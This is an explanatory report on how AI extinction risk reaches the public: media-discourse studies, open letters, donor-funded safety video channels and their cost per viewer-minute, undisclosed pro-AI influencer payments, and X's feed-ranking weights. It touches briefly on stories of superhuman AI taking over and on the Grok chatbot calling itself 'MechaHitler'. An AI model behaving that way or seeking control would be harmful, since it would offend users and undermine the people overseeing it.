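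The arguments about extinction also contradicted each other more often. When the models paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82% of the pairs on existential risk were contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. The disputes were mostly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued that personal AI assistants would block attacks by hostile AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that new technology has always prompted countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from mistakes.

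Listeners could follow the main lines of such a dispute, but about three-quarters of the conclusions in the corpus depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers usually stated their facts and forecasts but left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated. Pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85 against 5.47).

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how five channels discussed the use of language models in health, such as chatbots that offer therapy or help with a diagnosis, over two years from December 2022. It did not cover loss of control. After filtering, the dataset had 21,773 items, with transcripts for the videos. The discussion was generally positive and became more so. YouTube and TikTok were the most enthusiastic, and news was roughly neutral.

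| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Items placing the story in a wider social context | Items explaining how the models generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 31.5% | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 12.7% | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 6.2% | 1.1% |

TikTok videos and Reddit posts were the least likely to mention risks. The most common type of risk in the study was errors and other problems with the quality of information, which came up in 79% of news items and 76% of YouTube videos. Harm to the relationships that care depends on came up in only 3% of TikTok videos and 6% of Reddit posts, even though users of both platforms often discussed chatbots as therapists and companions.

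Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap partly to who produces the content, since professionals write news and press releases while ordinary users make most TikTok videos and Reddit posts. Length may also explain some of it. The median YouTube transcript in the corpus is about 14 times as long as the median TikTok transcript, and a longer item has more chances to mention a risk at least once. Counting risks per thousand words would make the comparison fairer.

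The ranking may not carry over to loss of control. People who post about planning a diet with ChatGPT usually like the product, while creators who make videos about losing control of AI have chosen to talk about a danger. The shortage of explanation probably does carry over. To follow the argument that training can produce a system with unintended goals, viewers need some idea of how developers make these systems, and almost no TikTok video in the corpus explained that.

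Reddit also has communities devoted to AI's dangers. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected posts from 2023 to 2025 in two of them, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and used language models to assign each post a main theme. "Alignment, existential and agentic risks" accounted for 146 posts, or 12% of the roughly 1,185 in the published breakdown. The largest theme, with 176 posts, was addiction and dependency. Fear was strongest in posts about autonomy, control and technical failure. The mix of themes mostly reflects the choice of communities, one of which exists to discuss addiction, so these percentages are weak evidence about Reddit as a whole. The posts do show that people who say they are worried about AI may mean that they cannot stop talking to a chatbot.

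### Statements, books and films as news

Loss of control is hard for newsrooms to cover because the danger lies in the future, experts dispute it, and on most days there is nothing new to report. An open letter gives an editor a date, famous names and a sentence to quote. Ryazanov and colleagues found that articles quoted people and mentioned leaders more often after ChatGPT's launch, which fits reporting built around who said what. In the health study, 75% of news items told the story through a particular person or event, and a new statement provides both.

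On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The New York Times reported the same day that industry leaders were warning of a "risk of extinction", and academic work such as *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites both the story and the statement. The statement's brevity made it easy to sign, because signatories did not have to agree on how or when AI might cause extinction. But people who read only the statement learned that prominent figures were worried without learning their reasons.

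The statement appeared one day before the end of the period that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, so warnings had already multiplied by then. The period also included a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but the researchers did not measure its effect.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. That mix of signers gave political and royal reporters, as well as technology reporters, a reason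 to cover the subject. More than 100,000 people added their names, but that count only reflects support among people who found the page and doesn't show how many heard about the statement.

Books and films keep a subject in the news for more than a day because they lead to reviews and interviews with their makers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* influences even people who reject it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critical paper, singles out the book and AI 2027 in describing that year's "dramatic resurgence" of claims about existential risk. It cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, who argue that stories of an AI takeover distract from the concentration of economic power. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. *The AI Doc*, a documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie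 Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and then went to cinemas. Its ticket sales do not include people who saw only the trailer or an interview with the directors. A resignation can also make news, as one did in September 2026.

### Where people get their news

Fewer people get news directly from news outlets than in the past. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2025, 54% of Americans surveyed had got news from social media or video platforms in the previous week, more than from television (50%) or from news websites and apps (48%). In the week after the January 2025 presidential inauguration, 22% had come across news or commentary from the podcaster Joe Rogan. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 21% of American adults, and 37% of those under 30, regularly got news from influencers on social media.

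Chatbots were a smaller source of news. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's report, 7% of people used them for news each week, including 15% of those under 25. Pew found in August 2025 that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and that about three-quarters never did. Chatbot use has grown quickly since, so these figures are probably too low for late 2026. Chatbot makers have a stake in the subject of AI risk, and a chatbot's answers about it may draw on the same news stories, forum posts and statements without making clear which is which.

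## What does it cost to put AI risk in front of millions of viewers, and who pays?

Since about 2025, AI safety organisations have put more money into online video. Some run their own channels, while others pay established creators or train new ones. Groups backed by AI executives and investors also pay creators, usually to praise American AI or attack its critics. Both camps want to reach people who haven't sought out the subject, which raises the questions of how much attention their money buys and whether viewers can tell who paid.

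### Channels, sponsors and bootcamps

Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, has been explaining AI safety for about ten years on his own channel and on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Rational Animations makes animated explainers with a full production team. Drew Spartz used to cover the AI industry on his channel, Species, and now mostly tells stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and one of its videos reached 10 million views after Spartz changed a word in the title.

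80,000 Hours started a video programme in 2025. Its channel, AI in Context, makes long documentaries with a professional crew and a former actor, Aric Floyd, as presenter. The first film retold AI 2027. The second was about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views for the first film. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and the second had 2.7 million. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, keeps a list of other people making AI safety videos, *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (Messinger, 2025). A reader added several French channels and a French video, made with advice from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, that had nearly five million views.

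An organisation can also pay established channels to reach their audiences. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to the Inquirer. One paid collaboration with another YouTube channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million with ControlAI as sponsor. Those channels already had subscribers, few of whom would ever have searched for ControlAI. The Inquirer doesn't give the fees, so these figures don't show whether the sponsorships were good value.

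The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, pays creators through its digital media accelerator. The accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

Other programmes pay for training. The eight-week Frame Fellowship ended with the Berkeley gathering where Jeffrey Ladish spoke about jargon. Its dozen or so fellows, most of them new to AI safety, had to devote 60% of their output to AI's impact on society, which includes workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, who spoke there about the lack of diversity in the room, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women and posts mainly about AI and jobs. So people who worry about extinction are paying for some videos that never mention it.

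Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp in July 2026, set looser rules for its videos, which could be about anything that wasn't carelessly wrong or needlessly cruel. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free at Lightcone's Berkeley campus and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day or leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, paid part of the cost. The organisers accepted that most of the videos would not find a large audience, betting that a few of the creators would.

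### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, including AI safety videos, and Marcus Abramovitch hands out grants there. In September 2025 the two published a way to compare such videos by cost. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, modelled it on the work of GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

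quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They divide the result by the cost of the videos, counting unpaid work at market value and subtracting advertising income.

The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes, and the other three are judgements. Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with influence, money or useful skills. Qf, or fidelity, is how well the video gets an important message across compared with the average Robert Miles video. If you would trade four minutes of some video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 1/4. Qm, the alignment of the message, runs from 1 for the message you most want people to hear to −1 for its exact opposite. A donor who cares twice as much about recruiting researchers as about pausing AI would give a video that calls for a pause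 a Qm of 0.5, while a donor who wants faster AI development would give it a negative score.

For comparison, Chen and Abramovitch looked at a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, which would have cost about $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar, before the cost of making the advertisement. Promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10.

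The AI in Context film on AI 2027 got 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, 70 times the Super Bowl figure. It had 8.9 million views, and viewers watched an average of 29% of its 34 minutes, which comes to about 88 million viewer-minutes. The team reported 1.4 million watch hours, or 84 million viewer-minutes, the total used for the per-dollar figure. The team put the cost at about $160,000, of which about $50,000 was direct spending and the rest some 450 hours of staff time. The table leaves out the three quality weights.

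| Video or channel | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl advertisement, 2025 | 60 million | $8 million | 7.5 |
| AI in Context, film on AI 2027 | 84 million | about $160,000 | 525 |
| AI in Context, film on Grok | 25 million | about $174,000 | 144 |
| Robert Miles, Chen and Abramovitch's estimate | 32 million | about $1 million | 32 |
| Robert Miles, his own figures | 144 million | about $300,000 | 479 |
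| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 4.2 million | $26,000 | 160 |

The first film's figure is somewhat too favorable. 80,000 Hours announced the film in its newsletter, and the $160,000 doesn't include the cost of the advertising that had attracted many of the subscribers. The film was also unusually successful, and the next one achieved about a quarter as much per dollar. A commenter on the measure pointed out that it covers only channels that survived, so a donor considering funding a new channel should expect less than the average.

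Video may not be cheaper than the press. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, calculated 254 minutes per dollar for its work. The founder thought this might be too high, because the figure rests mostly on circulation and many people who buy a newspaper skip any given article.

The measure soon appeared in a fundraising pitch from Mox, a San Francisco workspace. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers donors and applicants about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and calls this "attention arbitrage". In the introduction to the original post, Chen had mentioned running a creator fellowship at Mox, so the people who designed the measure also stood to use it.

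### How far a score can move

Chen and Abramovitch asked for corrections, and several creators responded with recalculated results on the EA Forum, where the post is titled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips about AI on TikTok, raised his score from 18 to 389.

Trazzi said that the estimate of his viewing time was too low by a factor of ten, and that the clips had cost $8,000 (four weeks of work on a grant of $2,000 a week), not the $24,000 that Chen and Abramovitch had counted. Abramovitch did not accept the lower cost and raised his own figure to $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and the unpaid weeks took time too. With Trazzi's 4.15 million minutes and Abramovitch's cost, the clips come to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting.

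Abramovitch gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1, arguing that short clips reach a poor audience and convey little. Trazzi replied that more than half of his viewers were in rich countries, that 61% were over 35, and that the most-watched clips ran for two to four minutes. He first gave the clips a fidelity of 0.9, then halved it when another commenter doubted that anyone scrolling through TikTok is that attentive. His final weights were 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1. Abramovitch's weight gives a score of 16 and Trazzi's gives 160 for the same clips at the same cost.

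Miles thought the estimate of his channel's cost-effectiveness was too low by a factor of between 12 and 15. Chen and Abramovitch had assumed costs of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, while Miles counted about $300,000 in grants. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. That seems right for a donor who wants to know what it would cost to fund someone else to do similar work, because few people can work for years on savings. Chen and Abramovitch also left out Miles's appearances on Computerphile, which is harder to defend. He estimated those at 97 million viewer-minutes, about twice as many as on his own channel.

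The audience weights are based on little evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at Mox or at a regular social event, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles, and three said they worked in AI safety partly because of him, so Miles's audience got a weight of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations. Abramovitch conceded that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. That sample suits a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but one who wants voters to care about AI would need to ask different people. The two also considered using income as a proxy, which would count an average American as about seven average people, but decided it was too controversial.

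Chen said they trusted the ranking of channels more than the value of a single unit. Michael Dickens, another commenter, tested the ranking by counting views per dollar instead of viewer-minutes. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, followed by AI in Context with 36, Species with 35, Miles with 7 and Rational Animations with 5. When Dickens combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, AI in Context came first and the TikTok clips fifth. AI in Context and Species stayed in the top three in every version. Doom Debates, a debate show about AI risk, came last in every version. Its host, Liron Shapira, objected that the measure undervalues young channels, whose early spending brings results later. The show has continued, and Shapira describes it as almost entirely viewer-supported in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*

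Dickens and Abramovitch disagree about whether a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. Another commenter asked whether it was better for 100 million people to watch a two-minute introduction or for 4 million to watch an hour. The hour scores slightly higher under the formula, with 240 million viewer-minutes against 200 million, but the commenter preferred the introduction. Abramovitch would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute.

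Spartz cited advertising prices to argue for long videos. He estimates that a view of a long YouTube video earns 10 to 100 times as much as a view of a short one, because viewers of long videos are more likely to buy what the creator recommends. The price gap is evidence from people spending their own money, but buying a product differs from coming to believe that AI is dangerous. One of Trazzi's clips gives an idea of what short videos achieve. It got 1.4 million views, 15.5% of which lasted to the end, and brought in about 11,000 new followers, fewer than one per hundred views.

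### Watching and acting

The 80,000 Hours team values an hour spent watching its films at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be people it hopes to recruit, and they engage more passively, though most would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. The first film cost about 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 34 cents and $34. The team thinks that even $34 would compare well with other programmes it considers worthwhile. Messinger also acknowledged that the team had not settled on an end measure and did not know how much impact the films were having.

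A reader of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* argued that counting viewer-minutes is like counting the bed nets that charities hand out to prevent malaria. A good evaluator would count the cases prevented, because an unused net does nothing. Abramovitch agreed that donors really want to buy outcomes such as career changes, protests and letters to the government, but defended viewer-minutes as an imperfect stand-in.

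Letters to representatives are the easiest of these to count, and a video with fewer views can produce more of them. In May 2025 Siliconversations, a small channel that has received money from the Future of Life Institute, urged viewers to write to their representatives with a tool from ControlAI. The video led to about 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. Rational Animations' collaboration with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails, according to Trazzi's account of conversations with ControlAI. Trazzi attributes the difference to the smaller video being entirely about sending the email.

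As with any letter count, many of the people who sent letters probably agreed with the film before they watched it. The larger film may have introduced the subject to people who will act later or never. Abramovitch thinks big career changes often take one to three years of contact with a set of ideas, and nobody has followed viewers of these films for that long. A survey of viewers, repeated a few months later and compared with similar people who had not seen the film, would be more informative than further work on the weights.

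### Paid praise for American AI

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but must name its donors. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future was setting up an offshoot, Build American AI, to run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. Build American AI is a nonprofit, and Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that nonprofits of this kind, which critics call dark-money groups, do not have to report their donors.

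In 2026 WIRED found that Build American AI was also paying lifestyle influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a two-phase campaign. First, influencers included some praise for American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. Later, marketing agencies asked creators to present China's progress as a danger to jobs, privacy and national security, and supplied scripts they could deliver while cooking or looking after children. Some creators took the money, while others said they were uncomfortable with turning lifestyle content into politics.

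The Russian outlet The Insider reported in *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* ("American nonprofit paid for a social media campaign in support of AI") that agencies offered $5,000 per TikTok video for the China phase. One suggested script had the creator say that they had just learned how hard China was trying to overtake the United States, that China might get their children's data, and that they were on Team USA. Leading the Future lists executives of the data company Palantir among its supporters. Palantir and OpenAI both denied funding either organisation.

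Nobody has published view counts for the campaign, but the arithmetic above gives a rough idea of how many views its videos would need. If an average view lasts 25 seconds, a $5,000 video needs about 90,000 views to match the Super Bowl advertisement in viewer-minutes per dollar, and about 1.9 million to match Trazzi's unweighted figure of 160. The weights would be useless here, because a donor to Build American AI would score every message the opposite way.

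Much of the AI industry's political money pays for messages that aren't about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns before the November midterms. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement, and another praised a Texas Republican as a warrior for it. Viewers would have learned nothing about AI from either. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics as they faced hostility from both parties.

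### What a tracked link can prove

In November 2026 Philip Dowdell published the most detailed investigation of undisclosed payments so far. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry, and that most of their posts did not disclose any payment. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI over more than a year. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. Dowdell thinks that Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company, organised the campaigns.

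The evidence is that the shortened links in influencers' posts send readers to the article through an address at mycreator.studio, too quickly for them to notice. That address includes a code for the influencer and the campaign, so somebody can count the clicks each influencer brings in. Dowdell searched X for posts whose links took this route and found more than 8,000, most of them about subjects other than AI.

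Two findings connect the route with Urban Legend. Many of the pages it leads to have "urban_legend" in their web addresses as the visitor's source, and none lists only a different source. In 2022, WIRED identified another web address as Urban Legend's, and links using that address were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. The evidence for payment is WIRED's earlier reporting that the company pays per click or other action, along with terms in the company's web code from December 2023 that promise creators fees for the same things. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to sign up with Urban Legend and become a "paid influencer".

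This is good evidence that the influencers were working through Urban Legend. It is weaker evidence of who was paid what, because no record of an individual payment has come out, and an influencer paid by the click might earn almost nothing from a post that readers ignored. A link also doesn't identify the client. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI, and several campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with links to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Nvidia stood to gain from some of the campaigns, but Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* notes that nothing conclusively connects the company to them. Some of the influencers may have believed what they posted.

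Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for more safety and openness from AI companies, so it had a reason to look for misconduct by the industry. It published its data, so others can check the links. Cybernews reports that Urban Legend seems to have changed its redirects after the group contacted it. The company declined to comment on the investigation. The change is consistent with an attempt to hide the system, but a firm might also drop a method because an opponent had learned to track it.

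Reports of the finding became less careful as it spread. Model Republic called the payments likely and linked only some of the campaigns to dark-money groups, but Cybernews opened by saying that a couple of such groups had paid all of the influencers. TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* reported that the participating creators had a combined 14 million followers. That total counts people who follow several of the creators more than once, and many followers would never have seen the posts.

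Another investigation, Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, relies more on timing to link Leading the Future with several sockpuppets, accounts whose operators hide behind false identities. An X account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI registered as a company in July 2025. It posted ordinary jokes until October, when Build American AI began campaigning publicly, and then turned to AI. It argued constantly with "Jonathan Doomer", an account presented as a worried AI sceptic, which had begun posting about AI on the same day. The matching dates are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than a shared redirect would be. Johnston founded The Midas Project, so both investigations come from the same side of the argument.

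### Who pays, and who tells the viewer

The AI safety side has been more open about the payments that reporters have described, though it also has gaps.

| Who pays | What the money buys | What the audience can find out |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sponsored videos, including one on SciShow | ControlAI and Green both confirm the deal |
| Future of Life Institute | Grants to about 30 video projects | The institute publishes the scheme and its budget |
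| The Midas Project | Leighton Woodhouse's YouTube videos | Woodhouse names his employer |
| Build American AI | Lifestyle and China-themed posts | At least one post had an advertising label but at first no payer; donors can stay secret |
| Urban Legend's clients, mostly unknown | Posts on X that link to articles | Usually nothing |

In the simplest case, Woodhouse begins *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* by telling readers that he now works for The Midas Project and that his job is to make its videos. On the other side, Melissa Strahle, an influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers, labelled an April 2026 post as an advertisement for investment in American technology but did not name the advertiser. The Insider later found that the post now mentioned a partnership with Build American AI, but most of its eventual viewers had probably seen it by then.

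The comparison is uneven, because nobody appears to have searched for undisclosed safety-funded posts as thoroughly as Dowdell searched for Urban Legend's links. A viewer who sees a fellow's video in a feed also can't tell that a 60% rule encouraged the creator to choose the subject, unless the creator says so. The original source of the money can be equally hard to trace. When the Inquirer asked about the movement's largest donors, Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who has funded the field for years, did not reply.

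Both sides are well funded. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the midterms, including money from Anthropic, which disagrees with much of the industry about regulation. Transformer reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million on the primaries by June, while Public First, a rival that supports stronger safeguards, had spent more than $13 million. The Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month for video is small by comparison, but AI safety donors had already spent far more than that on elite institutions. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money from the two camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

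Disclosing the funding also doesn't settle whether a creator should take it. In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder turned down an offer of funding for videos on AI risk. The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, thought the offer was a mistake in her case but normal for other channels. Foundations and government departments have long paid for children's educational television, and few people mind, because the programmes teach what is already known. Hossenfelder's viewers come for her judgement of ideas, which a grant would compromise.

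The distinction is useful, but AI risk fits the educational model poorly. Educational television can teach the alphabet without controversy, whereas experts disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. Funding a creator to explain how developers train a model is similar to funding educational television, but a grant to explain why AI will probably kill everyone pays for one side of an open dispute, even when the creator sincerely holds that view.

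Green dealt with the problem by covering several views. Besides the sponsored SciShow episode, he published unsponsored interviews with critics of AI companies' hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel. He told the Inquirer that he took all of them seriously but leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill us.

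## How does a recommendation feed decide who sees a post about AI risk?

Most people who see a video in a feed see it because the platform's software predicted they would respond to it, even if a donor paid for the video. This process is easiest to follow on X, which published the working code and most of the settings for its main feed, For You, in August 2026 and has updated them since.

### Which posts are in the running

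When a user opens For You, the software first collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. To find the others, one model turns the user's recent activity into a list of numbers, another does the same for posts, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's, as X (2026) explained with an earlier release in May. Users who often like posts about AI research will get more of them, but a good explainer can miss newcomers before any ranking takes place, because people who have never responded to the subject may get no posts about it.

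The software then removes posts that the user has already seen, that come from accounts the user has blocked, or that contain words the user has muted. Someone who mutes "AI" because they are tired of hearing about it won't see posts about AI risk that contain the word. The software also removes old posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), puts the limit at 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's AI-assisted analysis of the code, finds that it depends on how the post entered the pool. According to the same analysis, 50 posts remain after ranking and the user is shown 35.

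X applies stricter safety rules to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows. Its broadest spam filter catches some legitimate posts, so X uses it only on posts from strangers. A campaigner's post can therefore keep getting likes from followers while nobody new sees it.

### From predicted responses to a score

For each remaining post, a model estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of several dozen actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

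score = sum of (predicted probability of each action × its weight)

In August, X's feed gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Pressing "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, and a report −234. X changes these weights often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a creator who reads each release with help from the chatbot Claude, covers a release from after 24 November. Mick found that a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had moved to −55.72 in four steps.

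In X's ranking code, the weight for reports multiplies the chance that a given viewer will report a post, not the number of reports the post has received. Many people missed this in August, when they divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct the mistake. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. Antipov adds that the ranking counts a negative reaction only when the person saw the post in their home feed. Opponents who share a link to a post about AI and report it together should therefore have little effect on its ranking, though their reports might still affect X's other moderation systems.

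None of the published terms measures whether a post is accurate. The nearest thing to a quality check is the weight on negative reactions, but people's reactions to a post may not reflect whether it is true.

### An explainer and an alarming clip

Suppose a researcher writes a careful thread on how developers train AI models and why a model may end up with goals nobody intended, and a creator posts a short clip warning that AI is about to kill everyone. Ines reads AI news daily and follows the researcher. Tom uses X for football and follows neither. The probabilities below are invented. The weights are the ones Mick reports, except for the reply weight, which is the August figure.

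| Action | Weight | Ines, explainer | Ines, clip | Tom, explainer | Tom, clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 6% | 3% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Press "not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Score** | | **0.237** | **0.034** | **−0.093** | **0.110** |

Tom's score for the clip, for instance, is 0.03 × 0.708 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.005 × 20 − 0.002 × 55.72, or about 0.110. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, so the clip scores 0.082 for Tom and 0.026 for Ines. If a post needs about 0.05 to appear in either feed, Ines sees only the explainer and Tom sees only the clip. The formula is the same for both, but Tom is much more likely to react to a threat than to an account of how training works.

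If Tom replies that the clip is nonsense, his reply counts as much as a thank-you. The clip would lose its lead if the chance that he presses "not interested" rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, because its score would fall just below zero and X sorts posts with negative scores beneath all the others. If the researcher rewrote the explainer so that Tom had a 1% chance of copying the link to send to a friend, it would score about 0.097, or 0.073 after the discount, and Tom would see it.

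The example leaves out dozens of other terms, including one that adds a little to the score for each second a user is likely to spend on the post. That term would raise the explainer's score for people like Ines, who would read to the end, but would raise it only slightly for Tom.

### How a post spreads further or stops

After calculating the sum, the software makes several adjustments. When several posts by one author are competing for a place in the feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones fall towards a floor of 25%. If a campaigner posts five warnings in a morning, most of them therefore compete at a reduced score. The software also moves similar posts apart to make the feed more varied.

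A feed may show new posts from small accounts to strangers as a trial. In August, X could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place in a stranger's feed, if the post had been displayed fewer than 1,000 times. According to Mick, the trial now covers accounts with up to 50,000 followers, lasts for the first two hours or 200 views, and depends partly on early likes. X also now limits the trial to people who read the post's language, so someone who reads only Spanish won't see an English post on AI risk this way.

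The responses influence who sees the post next. According to Antipov, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave in similar ways. If the first football fans to see the clip press "not interested", the software will predict that other football fans won't be interested either, and the clip will stop reaching them even if AI enthusiasts still like it. If those first viewers reply and share the link, more football fans will see it, until the post gets too old for the feed.

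X has begun labelling posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of posts with the reply label. Without its replies, the clip's score for Tom would drop from 0.110 to 0.010. The matching label for shares could hurt a clip that ends by telling viewers to send it to everyone they love. Mick thinks the labels already affect ranking but could not confirm it, because one of the switches isn't in the public code. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X also withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to keep spammers from getting round them.

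### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube's homepage works in similar stages. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* explains that a small model that needs little compute first picks candidates from a huge catalogue, and a larger, more accurate one then ranks them. A YouTube viewer usually has to choose a video from its title and thumbnail, so a creator can change how viewers respond to a video by changing only those.

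YouTube can carry a film about AI risk far beyond its first audience. Only 4% of the traffic to the first AI in Context film, on AI 2027, came from outside YouTube. Many early viewers came from the 80,000 Hours newsletter, but the share of people who clicked on the film when YouTube offered it rose over time. The team, which kept testing titles and thumbnails after the launch, concluded that the viewers YouTube found liked the film more than the newsletter's readers had. When Hank Green told his followers to watch the second film twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone, the team saw no obvious jump in views, though it thinks he brought in subscribers.

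Many creators also believe that YouTube holds back videos that mention killing or suicide, so they bleep the words. The 80,000 Hours team had mixed evidence on this. Its film on Grok didn't appear on one of YouTube's leaderboards despite having enough votes, but it still drew plenty of views.

According to reporting from December 2021, TikTok's software predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Watch time matters more in a feed where videos play automatically, because the user doesn't have to click on anything. Someone who watches a frightening clip to the end out of dread gives the software much the same signal as someone who enjoys it.

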